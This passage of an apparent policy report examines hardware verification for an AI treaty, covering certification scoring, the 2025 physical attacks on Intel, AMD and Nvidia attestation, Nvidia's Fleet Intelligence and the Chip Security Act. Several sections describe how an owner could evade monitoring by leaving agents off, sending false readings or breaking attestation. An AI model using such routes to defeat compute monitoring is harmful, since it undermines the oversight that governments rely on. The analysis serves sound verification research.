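The total is 37 points. If no easier attack exists, the device earns the top grade, which requires at least 35 and means the device resists attackers with "High" potential.

Under a treaty, the same device would score lower. Its owner can work on it undisturbed, so it loses the five points for opportunity. If the parties publish the design so that both can check it, the device also loses the three points for secret documents. That leaves 29 points and a grade of "Moderate". CEN-CENELEC, the European standards bodies, published a question containing a similar complaint, that the method gives closed designs "free brownie points" for their secrecy.

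The scale also stops well below what a state can do. Its longest time band begins at one month, which ENISA counts as 180 hours of work, so an attack that takes six weeks scores the same as one that takes six years. In *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), ENISA adds a band for attacks longer than four months but expects evaluators to spend only about three person-months testing a new chip from scratch. The most expensive class of equipment starts at €200,000. The smartcard guidance also treats an attack as impractical if devising it would take 2,000 sample devices, or fewer for small production runs. A state that owns a million AI chips could use up 2,000 of them, or 0.2% of its stock.

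One rule from the smartcard guidance would also work well for a treaty. If devising the attack reveals a master key that all the devices share, evaluators give no points for repeating the attack, because the attacker has nothing left to do. In the cost formula, *c* falls to almost zero. Treaty hardware should therefore give every chip its own key, and testers should check that those keys are not derived from a common secret.

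FIPS 140-3 grades a security module's protections, not the effort needed to defeat them. According to the testing company atsec (2019) and Corsec's *FIPS 140-3*, the physical requirements rise over four levels. Level 1 requires production-grade components, and Level 2 requires evidence of tampering. At Level 3 the module must detect and respond to tampering, and at Level 4 it must also cope with environmental attacks, such as extreme temperatures. Utimaco, which promotes Level 4 modules, describes Level 4 in *FIPS 140-3 Level 4 Is No Longer Just for Governments* as the only level designed for places without guaranteed physical security. A rival state's data centre is such a place. But laboratories work from test requirements that NIST, the American standards institute, sets in advance, while a state will look for an attack those requirements don't cover.

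### Attacks on commercial hardware since 2025

Three results from the autumn of 2025 show what can happen when researchers attack commercial hardware without accepting its makers' limits:

- WireTap broke the attestation of Intel's SGX with physical access to a server and equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *WireTap Attack Breaks Intel SGX Security*, and Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) counts it among the attacks outside the scope of its products.
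- Battering RAM broke the isolation of SGX and the attestation of AMD's SEV-SNP with brief physical access and a device that KU Leuven, the Belgian university involved, priced at under €50, and The Hacker News (2025) reports that Intel, AMD and the chip designer Arm all called physical attacks out of scope.
- TEE.fail broke newer protections from Intel and AMD, and through them the attestation of Nvidia's GPUs, with physical access and equipment costing under $1,000, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*, while AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) rules out a fix and Intel kept to its earlier position.

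These prices cover the equipment but not the researchers' skill and time, so they understate the cost of the first break. They better reflect the cost of repeating it, which would be trivial for a state.

TEE.fail is the most damaging of the three for usage records. Nvidia's confidential computing relies on a protected virtual machine on the server's main processor, so breaching that virtual machine also undermines the GPU's attestation. SecurityWeek reports that an attacker could then run AI work without any of the protections. A verifier who trusted the attestation might wrongly believe that the agreed logging software was recording that work.

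Hardware vulnerable to Battering RAM also fails Ansari's more lenient standard, which allows hardware to be breakable as long as tampering leaves evidence. KU Leuven says that someone with access to a server's motherboard could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. An inspector would then find no evidence on the chip itself and would have to rely on an outer seal to detect tampering.

### Why a treaty cannot exclude physical attacks

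The makers' reply is reasonable for the market they serve. A company that rents computing from a cloud provider worries mostly about software attacks and dishonest administrators. The provider has locks and cameras, and it has a reputation to protect. Stronger protection can also make a chip slower or more expensive. A clear statement of what a product doesn't cover is more useful to buyers than a general claim that it is secure.

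Readers can easily miss that limit. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, part of a security guide, repeats without comment a claim by the company Vaultody that such hardware is "tamper-proof against physical access". A diplomat who relied on that claim in a negotiation would be assuming a protection that Intel and AMD explicitly decline to promise.

Under a treaty, the suspected attacker owns the building that houses the hardware. SecurityWeek's *Battering RAM Attack Breaks Intel and AMD Security Tech With $50 Device* reports that Intel urges customers to protect their machines physically, but the inspected party has no reason to protect its machines from itself. Gloria Z considers some physical attacks relatively easy for a state and counts all of them as in scope for a treaty, along with leaks through software and secret cooperation by the chipmaker.

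Makers also limit what they promise about attacks that are not physical. In April 2026, researchers published TDXRay, which showed that a server's operator could infer sensitive data from Intel's protected virtual machines. Intel says in its response, *TDXRay* (2026), that software inside the machine can prevent this if its developers follow Intel's guidance. AMD, in its own *TDXRay*, classes the techniques as known behaviours outside the protection it claims for its product. Under a treaty, the agreed monitoring software would have to follow Intel's guidance, and auditors from both sides would have to check that it did.

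The limit is partly a commercial choice. AMD's *SEV Firmware Arbitrary Code Execution* describes a flaw that an attacker can exploit only with physical access, but AMD still issued firmware fixes for it in December 2025. So makers can sometimes defend against more than they promise, and governments could pay them to promise more.

### How to read a survived test

Suppose a device comes through a test unbroken. How confident should a verifier be? The answer depends on how likely a fatal flaw seemed beforehand, *f*, and on how likely the testers were to find it if it existed, *d*. Bayes' rule gives the chance that the device still has a flaw:

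*f*(1 − *d*) ÷ [*f*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *f*)]

Suppose a device has a 50% chance of having a fatal flaw, so *f* is 0.5. If testers would find the flaw 70% of the time and the device passes the test, the chance that it is flawed falls to 0.15 ÷ 0.65, or about 23%. If they would find it only 20% of the time, the chance falls only to 0.4 ÷ 0.9, or about 44%. The figures here and in the table are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for real treaty hardware.

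| Chance of a flaw before the test | After surviving testers who find 20% of flaws | After 70% | After 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 17% | 7% | 1% |
| 50% | 44% | 23% | 5% |
| 80% | 76% | 55% | 17% |

A test that excludes physical attacks cannot find a flaw that only a physical attack would expose. For such flaws *d* is zero, so a 50% chance that one exists stays at 50% however long the testers work. The same applies to any certificate that repeats the maker's exclusions.

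More tests help if they are independent. If two independent teams that each find 70% of flaws both find nothing, the chance that the hardware has a flaw falls from 50% to about 8%. It would take six teams that each find 20% to do better than a single team that finds 70%. But real teams tend to read the same papers and use the same tools, so they may all miss the same flaw.

Organisers could estimate *d* by planting known flaws in some of the sample devices and counting how many the testers find. If testers found seven out of ten, that would suggest 70%, though with so few flaws the true figure could plausibly be from 35% to 93%. Testers may also be better at finding the kinds of flaw that organisers think to plant than kinds nobody has imagined.

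### What a break means for chips already in service

News that someone has "broken" a device can mean very different things for a treaty. The mildest case is a flaw in one product that its maker can repair with an update. AMD has released mitigations for one such flaw, described in its *SEV-SNP Guest Stack Pointer Corruption Vulnerability*. Chips already in service can stay in use, as long as the verifier rejects reports from the old version. If the flaw exposed keys, however, an update isn't enough. The chips also need new keys, and the verifier has to distrust any report that a thief could have signed with the old ones.

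Some flaws are in a chip's circuits, and only redesigned chips remove them. The researchers who developed the Battering RAM attack told SecurityWeek that no software or firmware update can patch it, and KU Leuven places the weakness in the hardware architecture. Petrie and Aarne estimate that redesigned chips would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older ones, so a treaty might have to operate with the flaw for that long. If the attack needs physical access, a sealed enclosure or a permanent inspector could compensate for the flaw in the meantime, but only once it was in place.

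The worst case is the failure of an entire approach. If a state learned to open any enclosure cheaply without leaving a trace, a new model from another maker would probably fail too. Attestations from chips already in use would no longer count as evidence, and the treaty would need another way to check compliance.

It can be hard to tell at first whether a break exposes a bad product or a bad approach. Gloria Z warns that a long list of flaws doesn't prove an approach is broken, since all complex systems have bugs, and suggests looking at where the flaws come from. By that test, the breaks of 2025 look like more than bad luck. They affected two makers and two generations of server hardware within about a month, and SecurityWeek quotes the Battering RAM team as saying that its attack "exposes the limits of today's scalable memory encryption". The breaks are strong evidence against relying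 on an unsealed commercial server that its owner controls, but much weaker evidence against relying on the same server inside a good enclosure, which an attacker would have to get through first.

### Who should do the attacking

Academics made all three breaks described above. They usually publish, so both sides of a treaty can read and repeat the work. They also tend to warn the manufacturers first. The Battering RAM team told Intel and AMD in February 2025 and published at the end of September. Under a treaty, such early warning could be a problem, because a company in one country, and perhaps its government, would know about the flaw seven months before the rival country did. The parties could require testers to inform both governments on the same day.

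A prize like the one CNAS proposed would attract people who don't work for any laboratory. But it would pay only for success, so if nobody claimed it, the sponsor couldn't tell whether the device was secure or skilled attackers just hadn't tried. Someone who did find a flaw might also be able to sell it to an intelligence agency for more than the prize.

National laboratories have the best equipment and the strongest reasons to keep their findings secret. Suppose a laboratory has a 90% chance of finding a fatal flaw if one exists, but only a 20% chance of reporting a flaw it finds. Outsiders would then hear about an existing flaw only 18% of the time, so hearing nothing would lower their estimate of the chance of a flaw from 50% to about 45%. The laboratory's own government would know that the attack had failed, which would lower its estimate from 50% to about 9%.

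This is an argument for having each state attack the hardware in its own laboratories before it signs, so that neither has to trust the other's results. But each laboratory would get sample devices, full plans and paid time to learn how to cheat. A state that found a flaw would have to choose between reporting it and saving it for later. Saving it would be risky, because the rival may have found the same flaw and may also plan to use it.

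States could share some results without sharing the method. The instructions for repeating an attack are the dangerous part, so a laboratory could hand over only the score and the test conditions. To check a claimed break, the other side could store a random number in a fresh device and ask the laboratory to read it out. This would also expose a government that falsely claimed a break as an excuse to leave the treaty.

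Under the European scheme, the developer may challenge the evaluators' rating, and a certification body decides if they can't agree. Rival states would still have to create such a body together and agree on access to the design plans. ENISA's smartcard guidance says reviewers can usually see the most sensitive design information only on the developer's premises, so Chinese engineers might have to do some of their work at an American chipmaker's offices, or the reverse.

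### When AI models look for the flaws

Designers have long trusted a security scheme more if experts have studied it for years without breaking it. An attack found by an AI model weakens that rule. Experts had reviewed HAWK, a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures that would withstand quantum computers, for two years without breaking it. *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, July 2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview, working with one researcher, found an attack that effectively halves HAWK's key strength. Each bit of key strength doubles the attacker's work, so halving the number of bits cuts that work by far more than half. Finding the attack took the model 60 hours and cost about $100,000 in usage.

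Two years of review had seemed to be a test with a high *d* in the formula, but it missed a flaw that a machine found in less than three days. One success doesn't show how often such searches fail. HAWK is also pure mathematics, which a model can study without physical access to anything, while an attack on an enclosure needs a laboratory and skilled people. But a model can read much of what makes up a verification device, including its firmware, its published circuit plans and its signature scheme.

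The certification scores also depend on skill being scarce. ENISA counts unattended machine time at a third, so if the model had worked alone, its 60 hours would count as 20 and earn two of the five points available for time spent devising an attack. In the invented example above, the device had 29 points left under a treaty. If a model could supply all the expertise, the device would lose five more and drop to "Enhanced-Basic", two grades below where it started. AI has already carried out 80 to 90% of the tactical work in one hacking campaign against computer networks, with people stepping in only at critical moments, according to an Anthropic finding cited by VentureBeat.

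HAWK's designers withdrew it the next day, as PostQuantum.com (September 2026) reported in *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. They could do this because nobody had deployed it. A signature check built into a chip's circuits cannot be withdrawn once the chip is deployed. Petrie's security blocks, for example, would each contain a fixed circuit for one signature scheme, so a break in that scheme would affect every block on every chip at once. Designers could reduce the danger by requiring valid signatures under two unrelated schemes, but this would take more circuitry.

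Testers can use the same models, and should do so before a design goes to the factory, while corrections still cost little. Test results should also be dated, because a device that survives attacks using the AI models of 2026 may not survive attacks using those of 2028. The parties would therefore have to agree to repeat the test as models improve, and to decide beforehand what happens if a device that passed last time fails.

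### No public attack yet on a treaty device

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have publicly and independently attacked a secure enclosure built for AI chips or a FlexHEG guarantee processor, and there has been little to attack. In April 2025 Petrie and Aarne listed both as future projects, and a year later Ansari still placed on-chip metering, including the guarantee processor, among mechanisms without working prototypes. Laboratories have tested the bank modules with the top FIPS grade, but those modules are far smaller and cooler than an AI server.

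The first such test could happen before the whole system is built. Because the FlexHEG design keeps the enclosure separate from the guarantee processor, a maker could seal an ordinary AI server with a random number inside, run it at full power, and give several copies to outside teams to open. Other teams could attack the processor's published plans at the same time. The finished device would still need its own test, since an attacker may find a way in where the two parts meet.

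## Adoption by chipmakers and governments

No treaty device has yet faced a public attack, but chipmakers and governments are already adopting weaker verification tools to enforce export controls. On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced that cloud companies outside the United States will have to use software that reports the location of the Nvidia chips they rent out. Some of what Nvidia and its customers learn might be useful for a treaty. But Nvidia runs the software, American officials use the results, and China had objected to tracking features before Nvidia announced any.

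### How Nvidia's position changed

The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require location checks on exported AI chips. Some policymakers also wanted kill switches, which would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia replied in August that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", because such features would give hackers a way in (Export Compliance Daily, 2025).

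That argument is strongest against secret access and remote control, and weaker against a tool that can only report and whose code anyone can read. Nvidia announced such a tool in December 2025. The company presented it as an optional service to help data centres find overheating chips and failing parts, and repeated that its GPUs contain no hardware tracking, kill switches or backdoors. But the software could also estimate a GPU's location, which, according to Location Business News' *Nvidia Introduces Opt-In Software to Track and Manage AI GPU Fleets*, was meant to help owners manage their equipment and notice unauthorised moves. Nvidia made the tool generally available in May 2026 under the name Fleet Intelligence.

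Nvidia was apparently more forthcoming in private. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman from Illinois who co-sponsors the bill, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had said they could meet the bill's location requirements. Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026) relays the interview, published on 12 November, in which Foster summed up Nvidia's reaction as "yeah, of course we can do this". Foster has an interest in the bill's success and admits that Nvidia never put anything in writing. Nvidia did not respond to the magazine.

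Foster's account became easier to believe 18 days later, when Nvidia issued a statement on 30 November making Fleet Intelligence compulsory for neoclouds (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the United States. Nvidia also promised to continue inspecting customers' sites after delivery. Bloomberg described the announcement as a shift from Nvidia's past opposition to tighter controls, according to *Nvidia export compliance push aims to 'protect American technology'* (Stanciuc, 2026).

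Nvidia made this change under heavy political pressure, the day before its chief executive, Jensen Huang, was due to appear before Congress. Scrutiny had grown after news reports about Huang's relationship with a technology executive whom American officials believe to be a Chinese spy (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*). So although the announcement is good evidence that Nvidia can deploy location checks, it does little to show that the company would have chosen to do so for commercial reasons.

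Nvidia has also accepted only compulsory reporting. Fleet Intelligence cannot change how a chip runs, so requiring it is compatible with the company's rejection of kill switches. Nvidia's 2025 objection to kill switches would still apply to a treaty that required chips to stop working when a state withdrew.

### What Fleet Intelligence measures and who runs it

The tool combines ordinary equipment monitoring with attestation. Nvidia's launch post describes the process, which runs roughly like this:

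1. The owner installs an agent, a small program, on each server.
2. The agent collects readings such as power use, temperature, errors, how busy each GPU is, and the state of its NVLink and network connections. It sends them to a cloud service that Nvidia runs.
3. The agent also asks the GPU for an attestation of its firmware and configuration.
4. Nvidia's own attestation service checks this against the company's reference values and returns a pass or a fail.
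5. The owner sees the results on a dashboard and can download them as a report.

These integrity checks run daily or when the owner requests one. The service is free, and Nvidia has published the agent's source code so customers can see what it collects. According to Stanciuc, the American export-control agency BIS uses the resulting records in its audits.

The launch post explains the integrity check in detail, but not how the tool determines location. PC Guide, citing Reuters, reports that the software estimates a chip's position from communication delays between the GPU and Nvidia's servers, about as accurately as an IP address lookup. This method resembles the delay-based checks that CSET recommends, but it gives an estimate instead of a strict limit on distance. Location Business News reports that the tool also uses the system's configuration data, which the owner may control.

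Nvidia says the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, which is a large trial but only about 0.5% of the 20.2 million AI chips that Epoch AI counted worldwide. Coverage should grow as foreign neoclouds comply. Some in Southeast Asia may already have had a reason to join. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* cites a report that cloud providers in the region must enter a monitoring programme to qualify as official partners.

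The new requirement leaves out American cloud companies, as well as foreign firms and governments that buy chips for their own use. Fleet Intelligence also provides attestation only for Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, although it can monitor the older Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H200. Location demonstrations have shown that the H100 can sign a challenge, so this limit comes from the service rather than the chip.

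### Whether a dishonest owner could deceive it

Nvidia designed the tool for owners who want accurate information about their own machines. The agent runs on a server that the owner controls, so an owner could mislead an auditor, most simply by leaving the agent off some servers, but also by altering it to send false readings. In December 2025 Nvidia described the data as "customer managed and customizable", which is convenient for a data-centre manager but makes the data weaker evidence for BIS.

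The attestation is harder to fake, although the TEE.fail attack of 2025 broke it on Nvidia's GPUs. Passing it shows only that the firmware is genuine, so a chip smuggled out of its declared building would still pass if it had the right firmware.

Owners take a greater risk by leaving chips unenrolled if Nvidia compares the enrolled chips with its sales records and sends someone to look for the rest. Those records would then serve as a partial chip register, and the tool could catch smugglers even though a determined owner can falsify much of the data the tool reports.

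These measures are not adequate for verifying a treaty. A state that wanted to hide chips could forge the chips' reports or buy chips through companies that the requirement doesn't cover. Using Fleet Intelligence to check a rival would also mean trusting Nvidia to provide the keys, the reference values and the service that decides whether a chip has passed.

### The Chip Security Act

Nvidia could drop its requirement at any time, but a law would bind both the company and its American competitors. Vietnam Star reports that Senator Tom Cotton and a bipartisan group of eight lawmakers introduced the Chip Security Act while the Justice Department was investigating alleged smuggling rings that had moved more than $160 million worth of Nvidia chips to China. In March 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed an amended version.

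The bill doesn't necessarily require anything inside a chip. The committee's definition of a "chip security mechanism", which Rehman quotes, covers software, firmware, hardware and physical measures. Periodic audits at the buyer's site would count, as would location checks using timed signals. On Rehman's reading, there are about four such options, any one would be enough, and the Commerce Department would decide which to require.

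The department would have to impose the requirement within a year of the bill becoming law. It would apply to covered chips that anyone exports, re-exports or transfers within a foreign country, and the mechanism would have to allow "reliable verification" of whether a chip had been illegally diverted. The requirement would apply only "to the maximum extent practicable", and only with techniques that were feasible and appropriate on the day the bill became law.

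Because the bill asks for techniques that already exist, companies might comply with something like Fleet Intelligence, or with inspectors and a stock list. Neither would put a guarantee processor or a secure enclosure into production. The bill's passage alone would therefore be weak evidence that treaty hardware was coming. The Commerce Department's choice of mechanism would be more informative, especially if the department set a standard that independent testers could check.

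Rehman, who has no legal training, considers the deadlines far too long. The May 2025 version had shorter ones, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened them. If the bill became law in December 2026, the main requirement could take effect as late as December 2027, though the department could act sooner.

The Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, opposed the bill in March 2026. Bot Mutiny reports that it called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". The bill's supporters, who have claimed since its introduction that the technology exists, can now cite Foster's account, demonstrations on the H100 and Nvidia's own requirement. The bill also partly addresses the objection, because a company that couldn't make timed signals work might still comply through audits, if the department allowed it.

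The fairest of the association's three complaints is "untested", because nobody has publicly tried to deceive a location check while in physical possession of the chips. The bill would still require "reliable" verification within a year. If the department accepted a weak method as reliable, companies would have little legal reason to pay for a stronger one.

Supporters of the Chip Security Act hope to pass it as part of the annual defence authorisation act, which Rehman notes almost always becomes law. By October 2026 the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version of the defence act for 2027, according to *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate* (Cooper and Burke, 2026). In November, MIT Technology Review listed the Chip Security Act as one of three chip bills under consideration for the Senate's version.

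On 3 December Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, backed a set of bills to tighten restrictions on chip sales to China. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) reports that Politico considered the endorsement significant. It improves the Chip Security Act's prospects if that bill is in the set. But on that date committee members had not yet secured the inclusion they wanted in the defense bill's final text.

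### A rule that gives buyers a reason to want verification

The Commerce Department has meanwhile created demand for verification without waiting for Congress. In November 2026 it issued a rule on remote access, aimed at Chinese companies that rent restricted chips abroad instead of importing them. *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole* (Dille, 2026) describes it as the first policy response to the scandal around Huang and as an interim final rule, which an agency can put into force before considering public comments.

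Martin reports that companies now need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil, where BIS sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Nvidia says it is applying the remote-access rules worldwide and wants Congress to give them a basis in statute.

A licence requirement gives honest buyers a reason to provide proof. Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at International Computer Concepts, an American reseller with a hub in Malaysia, told Martin that his company would adopt Fleet Intelligence if promising to do so would help its customers get approval. The prospect of approval is a stronger incentive than better maintenance data, and it could bring in data-centre operators who would never have volunteered to use the tool.

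However, the incentive doesn't match the problem very well, because officials need to know who is using a chip to enforce the rule, and a location check can't show that. Nvidia says the Fleet Intelligence agent collects only data about the machine and its state, which can show that a GPU is busy but not who is using it. The cloud company's customer records could provide that information if officials trusted them.

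Pressure to enforce the rule could therefore lead to better usage records, which matter more for a treaty than location data. But export officials need to know a customer's name and nationality, while treaty verifiers need to know how much computation went into a model, whoever trained it. A system built around customer checks could meet the new rule and still provide no information about a training run by the government that owns the data centre.

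### Other chip designers

A treaty would have to cover chips from other companies as well as Nvidia. The Chip Security Act would apply to "any covered integrated circuit product", so AMD would have to track its chips too. If only one American company tracked its chips, it might lose customers to an American rival that didn't, and the Act would remove that commercial objection. It would not address competition from Huawei and other Chinese suppliers.

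Google designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and has traditionally kept most of them in its own data centres, where it already knows their location. An export rule therefore puts little pressure on Google to prove anything to outsiders, but a treaty would put a lot, because a foreign verifier would have no reason to accept the company's internal records.

These companies have cooperated on components. AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia launched Caliptra, the open-source root of trust, in 2022, and Google started OpenTitan in 2019. They did so for commercial security rather than arms control. But a shared, published design is a better starting point for a treaty than a separate secret one in every product, because foreign engineers can study it once and then look for the same circuit in each company's chips.

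### China's objections

China first responded publicly to chip tracking by treating it as a security threat. On 31 July 2025 the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia to explain suspected backdoor risks in the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market. The regulator cited calls by American lawmakers for tracking features in exported chips. At the time, the Chip Security Act was only a proposal, and Nvidia had not announced its monitoring software.

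Chinese officials have since warned Nvidia against both tracking features and "potential backdoors and vulnerabilities", according to Vietnam Star. A thorough inspection might show that a chip has no backdoor, but it would not resolve the objection to tracking, which is the stated purpose of a location tool.

The regulator also told China's biggest technology companies to stop buying the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, the Financial Times reported in September 2025. Chinese companies that can't buy from Nvidia are likely to buy from Huawei and other domestic designers instead. Those chips carry neither Nvidia's keys nor its firmware, so American verification tools can't work on them.

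The United States has similar suspicions. It has paid telephone companies to remove Huawei equipment from their networks because it feared that a rival government could exploit it. If their positions were reversed, each government would probably make the other's arguments. Washington would hardly accept a Huawei service that reported the location and activity of American data centres to an agency in Beijing.

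China's complaints have been about American control over chips in China, so they don't show whether Beijing would accept a device that Chinese engineers had helped to design and that American data centres also had to install. Fleet Intelligence doesn't give outside governments a part in the design. They can read the agent's code but have no say over the keys or the attestation service.

### The US–China talks

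Talks between the United States and China could show whether either government wants verification. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, September 2026). Neither step requires one side to inspect the other's chips.

Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026) reports that Trump said afterwards that they had agreed on "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control". US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent added that the leaders had agreed humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America (November 2026) found no such agreement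 in the written statements released after the talks.

None of these reported commitments includes a way to check compliance. Chip hardware would also be poorly suited to verifying the military one, because a usage record can show that a model ran but not whether an officer considered its advice before giving an order. A numerical limit on training would create a much clearer need for verification. The talks are therefore evidence that both governments want to discuss AI risks, but weak evidence of demand for hardware to verify an agreement.

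### What a treaty could reuse

Those who welcome export-control tools as a step towards a treaty can point to the experience gained from using them. Treaty verification requires knowing how often the hardware fails for innocent reasons. A service that checks a large and varied fleet every day can measure this rate, which is hard to do in a laboratory.

If each chip were checked daily and one check in a thousand failed for an innocent reason, a fleet of 100,000 GPUs would produce 100 false alarms a day, which a modest team could investigate. The world's 20.2 million AI chips would produce about 20,000 a day, which would overwhelm almost any inspection agency. Nvidia already collects anonymous data on faults across its customers' machines. If it published the failure rates, negotiators could set realistic rules for missing or doubtful reports.

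Chipmakers are also more likely to maintain attestation services and train staff for export controls, which affect this year's sales, than for a treaty that may never exist. Customers learn what monitoring costs and how much it reveals. Officials learn how to follow up a failed check with an inspection and how owners explain missing chips. A treaty organisation could hire some of these staff and officials and copy their procedures without using American servers.

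The equipment itself is less reusable for a treaty with China because it depends on American institutions. Nvidia supplies its keys and reference values, and its results go to customers and American auditors. A treaty organisation might adapt the open-source agent, but it would need an attestation service that both sides trusted and a way to stop owners from altering the readings.

### Why adoption could make rivals refuse

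The opposing argument is that export controls lead rivals to see verification hardware as a weapon. When Nvidia announced its requirement, it called the move a contribution to American national security and promised customers in the United States and allied countries first access to its best chips. That gives Chinese officials little reason to regard the technology as neutral. They may also worry that accepting location reporting would lead to demands for remote control.

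Friendly countries may also resent chip verification. Rudometkin supports measures against smugglers but fears that the new rules could end up "vilifying an entire region", since honest customers in Malaysia who had already passed background checks now face another layer of compliance. Malaysia and Singapore could be useful hosts for neutral inspectors or landmark servers under a treaty, but they may be less willing if chip verification is first used to treat them as suspects.

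Export officials need only leads on smugglers, so they may settle for a cheap tool that a capable state could fool. Once companies have paid for that tool and trained their staff to use it, they will resist replacing it with a stronger one. Verification could then be widespread but too weak for a treaty.

In 2025 China's regulator questioned Nvidia because of a bill that had not passed, which supports the argument about distrust. But Fleet Intelligence deserves limited blame, since China's suspicion came first and a treaty between rivals would probably have needed jointly designed hardware anyway. Export controls seem likely to make verification easier to demonstrate but harder for governments to accept. On present evidence the harm to acceptance outweighs the help with demonstrations, because engineers could run large trials without a smuggling law, whereas a government that has publicly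 called tracking a threat would find it awkward to change its position.

That judgement would change most if the United States subjected its own data centres to the checks it demands abroad, because it could then present them as a common standard. The Chip Security Act would not extend the checks to American data centres, because its main requirement covers chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them.

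| Event to watch | Would suggest that a treaty can build on export-control tools | Would suggest that rivals will refuse them |
|---|---|---|
| The Commerce Department chooses a mechanism | It sets an open standard that chips from any country could meet | It relies on a closed service under American control |
| China responds to wider tracking | Officials propose joint tests or shared design work | Officials ban chips that carry location tools |
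| Huawei sells more AI chips abroad | It publishes an attestation system that foreigners can check | It advertises the absence of tracking |
| Southeast Asian governments react | They ask to run landmark servers or share in the results | Their companies buy Chinese chips to avoid monitoring |
| The US–China dialogue continues | Engineers from both sides start work on ways to verify limits | China makes the removal of tracking a condition of progress |
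| Washington reviews its own data centres | It accepts the same checks at home | It exempts them while tightening the rules abroad |

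## From working prototype to the world's installed chips

Export controls can spread weak verification tools quickly, but most of the stronger devices that a treaty needs exist only as designs. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, a 2024 MIRI report by Scher and Thiergart, estimated how long dozens of mechanisms would take to put in place. In April 2026, Ansari rated 20 mechanisms by their readiness.

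### How ready the parts are

Ansari reviewed proposals and engineering papers from 2022 to 2026 and used a four-point scale. It follows the technology readiness levels that engineers use to track an invention from idea (level 1) to working system (level 9):

- Currently deployable (levels 7–9): a functional prototype or a production system exists.
- Near-term (levels 4–6): the mechanism needs engineering but no fundamental research.
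- Requires R&D (levels 2–3): the idea is plausible, but nobody has a working prototype.
- Speculative (level 1): nobody has a clear way to build it.

Ansari places six mechanisms at the core of treaty verification. Inspectors could visit data centres now, and controls on chipmaking equipment are partly in force. On-chip metering, on-chip off-switches, proof of training and FlexHEG all still require R&D. Ansari's finding that the mechanisms a treaty most needs are the least mature therefore holds for the new hardware and the cryptography but not for inspections.

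Scher and Thiergart asked how soon each mechanism could be in place if governments acted with the urgency of the American response to 9/11. They rated feasibility as high if they knew of no major technical hurdle. A medium rating meant the mechanism needed some innovation, which a group of fewer than 200 experts could probably achieve in a year.

| Mechanism | Ansari, April 2026 | Scher and Thiergart, November 2024 |
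|---|---|---|
| Register of chips and owners | Near-term | High, under 1 year |
| Location checks by timed signals | Near-term in software | High, 2–4 years |
| Licences that limit a chip's use | Requires R&D if hardware enforces them | Medium, 1–3 years in firmware |
| Trusted execution environments | Requires R&D for treaty use | Medium, 1–4 years |
| Checking a training run from its records | Requires R&D | Medium, 1–5 years |
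| FlexHEG | Requires R&D | Medium, 2–5 years |

The two assessments are compatible on most rows because one describes what exists today and the other estimates how long an emergency effort would take. FlexHEG can lack a working prototype today and still be two to five years away under such an effort. The estimate of two to four years for location checks has held up well. Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence, a weaker tool, was in use within about two years without an emergency.

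Researchers disagree about enclosures. Scher and Thiergart allow one to five years for chips that destroy their own capabilities when someone tampers with them. Petrie and Aarne, who studied enclosures in much more detail, gave no date for one that could withstand an openly hostile state. Ansari does not rate enclosures separately, although FlexHEG depends on one.

Both assessments rest on limited evidence. Ansari's ratings are one author's reading of the public literature, with no panel of experts, and secret work may be further along than that literature shows. Scher and Thiergart call their estimates quick and preliminary, have low confidence in most of them, and describe their assumptions as very optimistic. The two assessments also rely on several of the same design papers, so their agreement that FlexHEG can be built is not independent confirmation.

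Ratings also go out of date. Ansari marked down trusted execution environments partly because they could not protect work spread over several GPUs, a limit that Nvidia had already removed. The rating still seems right, because physical attacks such as TEE.fail defeat these environments.

### From specification to deployment

A mechanism built into AI chips has to go through five steps:

1. In the specification, someone decides what the mechanism must record and which attackers it must withstand. For a treaty, rival governments would have to agree on this.
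2. Engineers design the circuits, the enclosure and the software. Scher and Thiergart think international inspectors may need to review the designs at this point, so that nobody hides a backdoor in them.
3. A factory manufactures the chips.
4. Testers attack finished chips and compare random samples with the approved design. If they find a flaw in the circuits, the work returns to the design step.
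5. Operators install the new chips, which gradually outnumber the old ones. Installation itself is quick. The cloud company CoreWeave took about three months in early 2025 and only weeks by the end of that year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

*Secure, Governable Chips*, a CNAS report by Aarne, Fist and Withers, gives the best-known estimate for the whole process, which Ansari cites. It estimates that development would take 18 months to 4 years if leading chip firms did the work, and that sufficiently wide deployment would take about 4 more years. If development began in January 2027, the mechanism would become widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Negotiations over the specification could delay the start, and the mechanism could need another round of design if it failed an attack test.

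### Three routes to coverage

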